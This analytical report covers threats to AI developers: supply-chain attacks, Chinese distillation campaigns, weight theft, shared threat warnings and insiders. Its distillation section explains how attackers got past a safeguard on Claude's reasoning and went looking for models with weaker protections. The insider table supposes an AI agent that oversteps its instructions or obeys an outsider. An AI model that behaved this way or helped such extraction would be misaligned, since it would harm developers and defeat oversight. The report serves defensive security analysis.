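A state-linked attack reached part of OpenAI's systems in 2026, though it doesn't seem to have targeted OpenAI specifically. On March 31, hackers inserted malicious code into axios, a free software library that very many programs use to fetch data from the web. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that it considers financially motivated. OpenAI said that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded and run the malicious version. Signing lets users' computers verify that the software is genuine. The company replaced its signing certificate as a precaution and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data or intellectual property.

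A week earlier, attackers had poisoned LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. The compromise reached Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading developers, but researchers blamed criminals. Contractors and AI developers probably have the most in common when attacks come through shared software, because both install the same free libraries and the attacker often doesn't know in advance who will install them. They therefore have a reason to exchange warnings even if no government has targeted both.

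### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

As far as the public record shows, the attackers who have taken the most from AI developers did it by querying their models, not by breaking in. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had run distillation campaigns against their models. Lawfare cites Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a campaign of 100,000 queries that Google reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in April.

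On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named six companies that had taken billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic published its own counts the same month, and had earlier given a figure for MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

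| Company | Period and purpose, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025, to train R1 and V3 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025, to train Kimi K2 and K3 | 23 million from May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025, to improve Qwen | 151 million from May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025, to improve M2 | 13 million in an earlier campaign |
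| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026, to improve Step 4 | No figure |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026, to develop reasoning | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies do not name. Its figures cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the companies, but they show how much the traffic has grown. Alibaba alone made more than nine times as many exchanges in three months as Anthropic had attributed to all the Chinese companies in February.

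A laboratory in Beijing cannot openly buy access to Claude because Anthropic does not serve China. It can instead use a proxy reseller, called a "transfer station", that has opened thousands of accounts elsewhere with false names and fake or stolen credit cards. The reseller forwards the laboratory's questions through these accounts and returns the answers, so Anthropic sees only a customer who appears to be in Singapore or Japan. Some other intermediaries automatically remove the details that would identify the user.

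**Bulk subscriptions** make this cheaper. A premium subscription has a flat monthly fee, priced for one person using it part of the day. If a team shares the account and uses it around the clock, each answer costs far less than under a plan that charges by the amount of text. The agencies therefore advise developers to compare each account's fee with its usage, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

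**Switching between routes** lets a distiller keep collecting answers after a developer notices. Its software holds a list of ways to reach the model, and if one stops working, it automatically tries the next. For example, when Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

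Some campaigns are much easier to spot than others. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, an average of one every 100 seconds. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day each. An analyst who looked at only one of Moonshot's accounts would probably take it for an ordinary customer's.

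The distillers most want the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from the method than from the result. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning and returns a reference that its own systems can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. This is closer to hacking than asking many questions is, because it defeats a technical control. But it still gives the distiller only text that the model has produced, not the weights.

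### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's list for DeepSeek can't be right as printed. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. A bigger problem is that DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list existed. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time.

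The most likely explanation is an imprecise summary. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have had the later versions in mind and put the end of the period too early. The mistake barely weakens the general accusation, which also rests on Anthropic's records from 2026. It matters more for the claim that Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the advisory's sharpest. The agencies call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and most of the models on the list came out too late to have contributed to V3's training.

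Anthropic's evidence has its own weakness, since Anthropic is accusing competitors and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. But some of the evidence is quite specific. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected its requests to it within 24 hours.

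China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making unfounded ones, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called them groundless, but mainly argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from one another's models through distillation. That argument addresses complaints about distillation in general, but not those about false identities and stolen cards.

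### Whether government awareness makes a company a state attacker

The six companies would count as state attackers only if they were acting on Beijing's behalf, and a government can know about a campaign without having ordered it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

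Su Bin's case shows that a profit motive doesn't rule out state involvement. He was a businessman who wanted to sell what he helped steal, but military officers did the hacking and the reports were meant for military intelligence. In the distillation campaigns, the companies appear to choose the models, pay for access and train their own products on the answers. Nobody has published evidence that they take orders from an intelligence service or give transcripts to one.

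Anthropic's report gives another reason to doubt that Beijing is in charge. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, to show the customers Claude's answers and keep those answers for training. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on a single person, including video from cameras outside military facilities. An engineer at a state-owned enterprise had revealed working passwords. DeepSeek passed on requests from people building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A security service running these campaigns is unlikely to have let the companies send such material to an American company.

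But a government that knows about a fraud and lets it continue is giving its companies some protection. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against the companies. The country's National Intelligence Law also obliges companies to assist intelligence work, so officials could presumably ask for the transcripts at any time. Beijing may therefore benefit from the campaigns without having planned them.

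On present evidence, the six companies are better described as commercial rivals whose government tolerates their fraud. They resemble the industrial spies at RAND's third security level more than the intelligence agencies at the fourth. Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum still lets agencies help against them, because it mentions malicious distillation without specifying who is behind it.

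The government may also know things about these companies that no developer can see for itself. The advisory covers the models of four competing American developers and describes how StepFun divided work among pools of employees' accounts. The agencies don't say whether they learned this from the developers or from spying. If it came from spying, the NSA could offer developers help similar to what it gives contractors, even though the two groups face different attackers.

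### How the attackers compare

| | Intrusions into defense firms | Phishing of AI experts and OpenAI staff | Distillation campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Chinese military officers in Su Bin's case, suspected Russian state hackers in 2026 | A suspected China-based group | Chinese AI companies, likely with government awareness |
| Aim | Weapon designs, contract documents and ways into other firms | Control of staff computers, for an unknown purpose | Training data for competing products |
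| Patience | A year in one network, more than five years in Su's conspiracy | A few emails | Months of heavy traffic, redirected within a day |
| Way in | Phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws | Phishing | Fraudulent accounts and resellers |
| What they reuse | Widely available programs such as Poison Ivy, China Chopper and Impacket | SugarGh0st, which attackers also used on governments and a telecommunications company | Networks of accounts that several companies share |

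The phishing of AI staff looks much like the start of a contractor intrusion. The hackers who breached RSA also began with a few emails and a plausible attachment. An AI developer has laptops, mail servers and administrators like any other company, and an intruder who wants its secrets will probably begin there. Much of what officials have learned from contractors should apply to that stage of an attack. CISA's advice to the defense organization, such as looking for an account used to log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time, would suit OpenAI equally well.

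Distillation has almost nothing in common with those intrusions. The actuator firm does not sell answers over the internet, so a transfer station would never appear in its logs, and a list of malicious domains from contractors would not include the accounts that Alibaba used. The companies with useful information for Anthropic about distillers are OpenAI, Google, the cloud providers and the services that resell access to several models. The agencies recommend that these companies share information with one another. They could use the contractor program's methods, but the exchange would need different members.

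Some of the distillers' aims also call for a defense that no contractor has. Z.AI first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One developer's precautions can send the attacker to a competitor. The same can happen among defense contractors, because hackers look for the weakest subcontractor that holds a copy of the drawings. Unlike copies of a drawing, though, AI models differ in their abilities.

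### Why there is no public case of stolen weights

No developer or government appears to have announced that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The best-known prosecution over AI secrets was of an insider, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, who took documents. Either states have seldom tried to steal weights, or they have tried and the public hasn't heard about it.

The lack of public reports of a theft is stronger evidence that none happened if a theft would have been likely to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability that a state has stolen a frontier model. The lack of reports lowers that to about 41 percent if a theft would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now, and to about 17 percent if the chance would have been 80 percent.

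The contractor cases suggest a low chance that a theft from an AI developer would be public by now. The hackers were inside the defense organization for about ten months before CISA began its response, and CISA published its account nearly a year after that. Su Bin's conspiracy lasted more than five years. These cases came to light among companies that increasingly had to report intrusions to the Pentagon, which AI developers don't have to do. Frontier models have been worth a major intelligence operation only since about 2023, so a theft by a patient attacker might well still be secret.

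Developers have also kept quiet about break-ins. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The break-in became public more than a year later, and only because people told the newspaper about it.

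Weights are harder to take unnoticed than design notes because the files are much larger. The 65 gigabytes that the C-17 hackers boasted of is about a fifteenth of a one-terabyte model, and an attacker sending 3-megabyte pieces, as in CISA's case, would need more than 300,000 of them to move the whole file. Their size makes a successful theft somewhat more likely to trip an alarm, at least where the developer has limited outgoing traffic, but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic reports that criminals who used Claude took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and they were less capable and less patient than an intelligence service.

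Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks the attempts are happening unseen. He believes Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American laboratories, and cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that these services probably already have access to important secrets, including model weights. He bases his argument on what China's spies can do, what they have stolen from other industries and how poorly the laboratories protect themselves. This makes attempts quite believable, but he does not identify a stolen model.

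The distillation campaigns are evidence against the strongest version of Arnold's view. Anyone with a model's weights can query it as much as their chips allow and read all its reasoning. If Alibaba had been given Claude's weights, it would have had little need for thousands of false accounts. Nor would another Chinese laboratory with the weights have tested more than twelve thousand requests to find which ones made Claude output its reasoning. These companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying in mid-2026. An intelligence service might have them and keep them to itself, perhaps to write attack code, because giving them to a company would risk exposing the theft.

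Distillation also gives a government less reason to order the theft. If its companies can get much of the benefit by paying for subscriptions, a difficult break-in adds less, particularly when the stolen model will be out of date within a year or two. This applies mainly to models sold to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. A government that wanted one of those, or an unreleased model, would have to break in or recruit someone with access.

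Attempts are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests. A successful theft of weights is possible, but there is no direct evidence of one. NSA officials may know more. If they do, they could help developers a lot by telling them, because a company deciding whether to pay for RAND's fourth level of security now has little to go on except a few phishing emails and other people's guesses.

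## What shared warnings can detect

The radar company found its intruder because someone at the actuator firm had spotted an odd domain name that the intruder used against both companies. The analogy's third premise is that a theft from an AI developer also leaves a trace that another company can look for in time to be useful.

### Four conditions for a useful indicator

An indicator stops a second attack only if the attacker reuses something, an earlier victim notices it, the warning arrives in time, and the receiving company can search for the indicator.

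Attackers reuse infrastructure to save effort. A group that runs many operations at once may send files from several victims to the same server, because setting up another takes staff time and creates another chance for a mistake. But nobody can warn others until someone notices the intruder, which is hard to do. Hackers had been inside the defense organization that CISA described for about ten months before the agency began its response.

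How fast a warning must travel depends on how fast the intruder works. Contractors have 72 hours from discovery to report, and DCISE sends its roundup of indicators once a week. That is quick enough against someone who stays for a year. But CyberScoop describes a case in which hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group, went from a developer's stolen token, a digital pass that replaces a password, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an intruder moved that fast through an AI developer's network, and nothing limited outgoing traffic, they could copy out a one-terabyte model in another 2.2 hours. A warning that came the next day would only help other companies, or help the developer work out what it had lost.

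A company can search for signs of an attack only if it has the right records. The radar company could do this because it had logs of the domains its servers contacted. A file fingerprint is useless to a company whose machines don't record which programs they run, and a list of internet addresses is little help in checking rented servers if only the cloud provider logs their traffic.

Suppose the attacker reuses something half the time, an earlier victim notices it 40 percent of the time, the warning then arrives in time in half the cases, and the receiver can find the trace in 80 percent of those. These numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the conditions combine. The chance that the exchange stops the second attack is

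0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08,

or about one attack in twelve. If the attacker is more careful and reuses something only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.016, about one in sixty. A better exchange could not make up for much of that. Even if every victim noticed, every warning arrived at once and every member searched perfectly, the exchange would still stop only one attack in ten.

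Stopping eight percent of operations may still be worthwhile for the Pentagon. For its fourth security level, RAND assumes that a leading intelligence agency can mount more than 100 ordinary operations a year. If 100 of them hit defense contractors, the exchange would stop eight, at a small cost to each firm. An AI developer worries mainly about the one operation that targets its weights, and an attacker has the most reason to prepare new tools for that operation.

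### Thirty earlier victims or four

The 40 percent chance of noticing depends on how many companies the attacker has already hit. If each earlier victim independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder, the chance that thirty victims all miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 96 percent. With four earlier victims, the chance that at least one notices is only about 34 percent.

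The defense industry has thousands of companies, while only a handful train frontier models. To match the thirty contractors, each of the four AI developers would need a 55 percent chance of noticing. That is conceivable, since a large AI developer can afford a better security team than a firm of eighty people, but it would be difficult against a patient state attacker.

Assuming that victims detect attacks independently overstates the advantage of a larger group. Victims often buy the same security products, so a malicious program that gets past one victim's defenses may get past everyone's. Suppose half of all attacks are invisible to everyone, and each victim has a 20 percent chance of noticing any of the others. Each victim's overall chance of noticing an attack is still 10 percent, but the larger group's advantage is much smaller.

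| Assumption about noticing | With 30 earlier victims | With 4 earlier victims |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 10 percent chance | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Half of attacks are invisible to all; otherwise each has a 20 percent chance | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The order of the attacks also matters, because the first target has no earlier victims to learn from. If an attacker targets five AI developers one after another, and each has the independent 10 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one earlier target noticed averages 18 percent across the five developers. For 31 contractors, the average is 69 percent.

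### Borrowing the contractors' victims

AI developers would not have to rely on one another for warnings if the government passed on indicators from all of DCISE's more than 1,300 members.

Shared warnings work when defense contractors and AI developers face the same hackers, or at least the same tools and servers. The most promising cases are remote-control programs like SugarGh0st, which attackers used against both a foreign ministry and AI experts, and poisoned software libraries, which reach any company that installs them. Shared warnings also work for flaws in common office products. The hackers who got into the defense organization's Exchange server in 2021 could have used the same flaws against any AI company that ran its own.

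Contractors' warnings don't help an AI developer if the intelligence service attacking it uses a separate team with its own servers and programs. Suppose the attacker reuses something from its earlier attacks on four AI developers half the time. Multiplying by the 0.34 chance that one of them noticed gives a 0.17 chance that their warnings would detect the new attack. The chance that one of thirty contractors noticed is 0.96, so their warnings do better only if the attacker reuses something from the attacks on them more than about 18 percent of the time. A developer can use both sets of warnings, but a service that keeps its best operations separate could easily reuse less than that, and the developer would receive a great many indicators that never match anything.

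### From file fingerprints to a state's intentions

Warnings differ mostly in what it costs the attacker to escape them.

| What the warning contains | What the attacker must do to escape it | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A file's fingerprint | Change one byte of the file | Victims and security companies |
| A domain or internet address | Register or rent another | Victims, security companies and the NSA |
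| How a particular program behaves | Rewrite or replace the program | Security companies and government analysts |
| An attack technique | Learn and rehearse another way of working | Anyone who investigates several intrusions |
| A software flaw that its maker doesn't know about | Find another flaw | Whoever discovers it or watches the attacker use it |
| A state's intention to rob a particular company | Change the plan | Mainly intelligence agencies |

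To share information about attackers' techniques, companies need common names for them. Many use ATT&CK, a public list kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the U.S. government. The list gives each technique a number, so one victim can tell another in a few characters that the intruder copied passwords from a computer's memory.

Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with the list and found a category for every one. But the list has no number for an AI agent that runs the stages of an attack by itself and decides what to do next. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used such an agent. The campaign got the highest possible risk score, 100, yet used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated medium risk. A bulletin that listed its techniques by number would have made it look fairly ordinary.

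Techniques are also becoming a poorer guide to who is attacking. Anthropic finds that methods that once distinguished the most dangerous users are spreading to the rest, and it considers the software that attackers build around the model a more lasting sign. The victim of an intrusion normally can't see that software, but the company whose model the attacker is using sometimes can. AI developers can therefore share a kind of warning that contractors lack. Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it passed intelligence on its cases to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Developers can't observe an attacker this way when the attacker runs an open model on its own machines.

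Private companies can therefore supply much of the information an exchange would share. Proofpoint found the phishing of AI experts, and Google traced the axios attack to North Korea, both without a government program. But Kalka said that 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is not commercially available, which suggests that the government adds something even among ordinary indicators, though AI developers might find much of that data irrelevant.

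The NSA and other agencies can read a foreign intelligence service's messages, recruit one of its officers, or break into the servers from which it plans to attack, none of which a company can lawfully do. They might learn that the service has orders to steal a certain developer's weights, or that it has rented servers near one of the developer's data centers. A warning based on such intelligence doesn't require an earlier victim, and it can be useful even if the attacker reuses nothing from earlier attacks.

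It has conditions of its own. Suppose the NSA has a 20 percent chance of learning of the plan, is willing to tell the developer half the time, reaches it in time in 80 percent of those cases, and finds it able to act in half. Then

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04.

These are also assumptions, and the result is still low, but it is two and a half times the 0.016 for indicators against a careful attacker. Of these factors, the government has the most control over its willingness to warn the developer. A warning puts the agency's source at risk, since the foreign service may wonder why the developer changed its security when it did. The agency will therefore sometimes keep watching without warning the developer.

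Agencies' general assessments of a country's aims are easier to share than a tip about a single operation. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized government expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Such an assessment could show whether China's intelligence services were more interested in a developer's weights, its researchers or its unreleased work, which would help the developer decide what to protect first. It would not identify which addresses to block.

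### New flaws and servers used once

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Defenders have no description of the flaw, so the first victim usually has to detect the attack from what the intruder does afterward.

Zero-days used to be expensive enough that hackers had reason to reuse each one many times, but AI is changing that. One automated workflow in Anthropic's September cases searched the built-in software of network appliances, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of a company's network. CyberScoop reports that it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Even if only a third were usable, that is about four a month, enough to use a new one against each of four AI developers. In the working draft *AI security policy*, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently favors attackers over defenders and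 may continue to for some time.

The main reason to take the lower figure for reuse seriously is that attackers can prepare servers, domains and programs for a single target. Someone who wants one company's weights can rent servers only for that operation, register domains that resemble the names of the company's suppliers, and have an AI agent write a program that has never run anywhere else. The indicators from that operation will be accurate, but they won't match anything in another company's logs.

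In practice, however, it is hard for an attacker to make everything new. An operation might have five stages: getting in, collecting passwords, moving to other machines, packing the files and sending them out. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of reusing something at each stage, independently of the others, the chance of reuse in at least one stage is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, which is much closer to the contractors' 50 percent. But victims benefit only if they record and share what happened at every stage, and a list of domains covers only some stages. Even a server rented for a single job can be configured like the attacker's other servers, and an analyst who has seen several of them may recognize the habit.

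Sharing a software flaw works differently from sharing an indicator. Once the software's maker publishes a fix, every company that installs it is safe from any attacker who tries to use that flaw. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape* points out that AI agents that find zero-days benefit society when responsible defenders control them, and it calls for stronger channels between companies and government. In Project Glasswing, a program to secure critical software, Anthropic used its Mythos model to find such flaws for defenders.

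The government could add flaws it has seen a foreign service use or collect. It might hesitate here too, because American agencies use secret flaws for their own spying and have to weigh that against the harm of leaving everyone's systems vulnerable. A developer that relied on the NSA to learn about zero-days would hear only about those the agency was willing to disclose.

### Account behavior and distillation

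Distillation campaigns fit the four conditions much better than break-ins do. The distiller has to keep querying the models for months, and resellers have a financial reason to use their accounts, cards and proxy servers for as long as they can. Several developers are victims at once, and each keeps complete records of what its customers did, at least for a while.

If we assume 80 percent for reuse, 90 percent for noticing, 70 percent for timing and 80 percent for searching in this case, the product is about 0.40, five times the result for contractors. It would be worth sharing payment cards, the addresses of proxy servers, and prompts that thousands of accounts send with only small changes. Anthropic says that the pattern of prompts distinguishes distillation from normal use, since a single question may look innocent.

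Banning an account does not by itself stop distillation, because the proxy network replaces each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

Anthropic treats a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gives the student model a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If each exchange counts as a transcript, a distiller working at Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would collect 10,000 in about five minutes. At Moonshot's rate of almost 300,000 requests in ten days, it would take about eight hours. Companies are unlikely to share warnings that fast. Shared warnings can't stop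 a distiller from getting its first 10,000 transcripts, but they can shorten a campaign and make it more expensive, which is worth doing when the distiller wants a hundred million answers.

False alarms are another difficulty. A developer might have 20 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers. A behavioral signal that catches 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags one legitimate account in a thousand would flag 18,000 distillers' accounts and almost 20,000 legitimate ones. If another developer could confirm that some of the flagged accounts used the same stolen cards as accounts it had already banned, the first developer could close those accounts with more confidence and investigate the rest.

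The receiver must also have kept the evidence. Some of Anthropic's customers have had agreements that it keep none of their data. ai.rud.is reports that the company is now moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because campaigns show up only across many requests. Under that policy, if OpenAI sent Anthropic a suspicious prompt in December, Anthropic could search November's requests but not September's.

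Other defenses against distillation require no warning. By default, Anthropic summarizes the model's reasoning before showing it to users. For Fable 5, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, also paraphrases short passages that the main model writes between tool uses. Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much these models improved on coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defenses are not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them. They still have an advantage over any indicator because they apply from the first answer a distiller collects.

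The government could probably help most by identifying the resellers, since a developer's logs show only the accounts. A developer that knew who a reseller was could act against the whole business instead of closing accounts one at a time.

### Whether AI developers could act on a good warning

A warning also has to reach people who can act on it. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That would be enough to keep out criminals, but not a government's skilled hackers. Rosen told the newspaper that neither company was fully at SL3.

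Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outside reviewer may rate a company too low by missing a good internal control, or too high by missing a weakness. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

The objection matters much less for state attackers, because Anthropic had already conceded the point. As ai.rud.is summarizes it, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says in an appendix on model-weight security that the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The appendix excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard of protecting against these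 attackers. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so this admission is consistent with a rating slightly below SL3.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, because it keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenses can mature. Stricter identity checks on customers and stronger barriers to distillation also give anyone who wants its models without restrictions more reason to steal the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) is most concerned about "Model 2", an unreleased internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He thinks its theft would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still leaves state attackers out of scope.

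There is other evidence that a developer's defenses have gaps. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) says they did it as part of a bug-hunting program. If three people could get in, an intelligence service probably could too, though the break-in doesn't show that the researchers could have reached the weights, which a developer should guard more closely than the rest of its network.

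Warnings could still help AI developers. RAND's list for SL3 includes the federal standard that defense contractors have to meet, so a developer near that level should be able to search its logs at least as well as the actuator firm. A company that can't stop a state attacker by itself arguably has more use for a warning than one that can.

The ten controls listed in the appendix affect which tips would be useful. One of them, binary allowlisting, lets a machine run only programs on an approved list. Where it works, it blocks a malicious program whether or not anyone has shared the program's fingerprint, so fingerprints, the easiest warnings to share, add little. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to weights, makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. These controls make a stolen password less useful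 to an intruder. A description of a new technique could help most with centralized monitoring, since analysts need to know what to look for. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the controls work because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten.

Suppose the NSA told a developer that a foreign intelligence service planned to use a specific administrator's account at one rented data center. The developer could cancel the account that day, tighten the limit on outgoing data and, if necessary, move customers elsewhere and delete the weights from that site. None of this would require SL4. If the NSA could say only that the service wanted the weights by the end of the year, the developer would have to strengthen all its defenses at once.

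That takes much longer. Rosen's list of improvements includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It aims to finish most of a broad program of security improvements by July 1, 2027, and to have comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 1. Even then, it says, it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

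A general warning given now could still change what the company does first or persuade its executives to accept a slower schedule, but it might also change nothing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the developers could do a lot more and should be required to. Under section 4(c) of NSPM-11, a developer could ignore even an excellent warning, as members of the contractors' voluntary program already can.

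## Insiders

The actuator firm's administrator caught an intruder because an engineer's computer was sending data to a domain nobody recognized. Suppose instead that the engineer wants the missile drawings for herself. She opens them on her own laptop with her own password, as she does every week, and saves copies to her personal online storage account.

If an engineer at a missile contractor stole drawings by uploading them to a storage service, the contractor would still have to report the loss within 72 hours, and the Pentagon could still assess the damage to the missile program. But Pentagon analysts would have almost nothing to send to other contractors. They would find no malicious file, and the upload address would belong to a service that thousands of companies use. The engineer's account name would help other companies only if she planned to steal from them too.

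An insider's theft would leave traces in the firm's own logs, but they would show a slight increase in activity that her job allows. Whether the increase is suspicious depends on her current work and whether she is about to resign. Her employer can find that out much more easily than a government analyst can.

### Six kinds of insider

An AI developer has to consider several kinds of people, as well as software, with authorized access. These insiders differ in what someone outside the company might learn about them first.

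| Insider | How it happens | What an outsider might know first |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | A foreign intelligence service pays or persuades someone who already has access | That the service is interested in this person |
| Coerced employee | Someone threatens the employee, or relatives abroad | That the service has used such threats before |
| Planted applicant | A government or criminal group gets its own person hired, often under a false name | The false name, and where else it has appeared |
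| Self-motivated thief | An employee decides alone to take material for a new job or company | The new job or company |
| Vendor's worker | A supplier hires someone whom the developer has never checked | Trouble at the supplier's other customers |
| AI agent with internal permissions | The software oversteps its instructions, or obeys an outsider's | How the same model has behaved elsewhere |

Planted applicants are the only insiders against whom an indicator feed works roughly as it does against hackers, because the people who place them reuse so many details. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for helping North Koreans pose as American remote workers. She kept the employers' laptops running in her house so that the workers seemed to be logging in from there. More than 300 American companies had hired them. In a similar scheme, according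 to prosecutors, an overseas worker reached export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A company that discovers such a worker can share the stolen identity, the résumé and the laptop's delivery address, so that other companies can check new hires against them.

Unlike other insiders, many coerced employees would probably like to be caught, or at least helped. They need someone they can tell without losing their jobs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes employee coercion and office break-ins among the attacks the company considered. No case of coercion at an AI developer appears to be public.

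### How Linwei Ding took Google's documents

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software that makes AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centers and had access to confidential documents about this technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers to outside storage services and limited network access for employees who traveled to China. It also had an "impossible location" alarm, which was meant to go off if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

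The Wire China, which followed the trial, dates Ding's first contact with a Chinese recruiter to August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022, the recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little result. In June 2022, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Engineers often get private messages about jobs, so an indicator feed would have had nothing to match.

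Two months later Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and invited him to tell the startup's engineers about it. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. A security officer would have immediately recognized this exchange as a warning sign, but Ding was the only person at Google who could have reported it.

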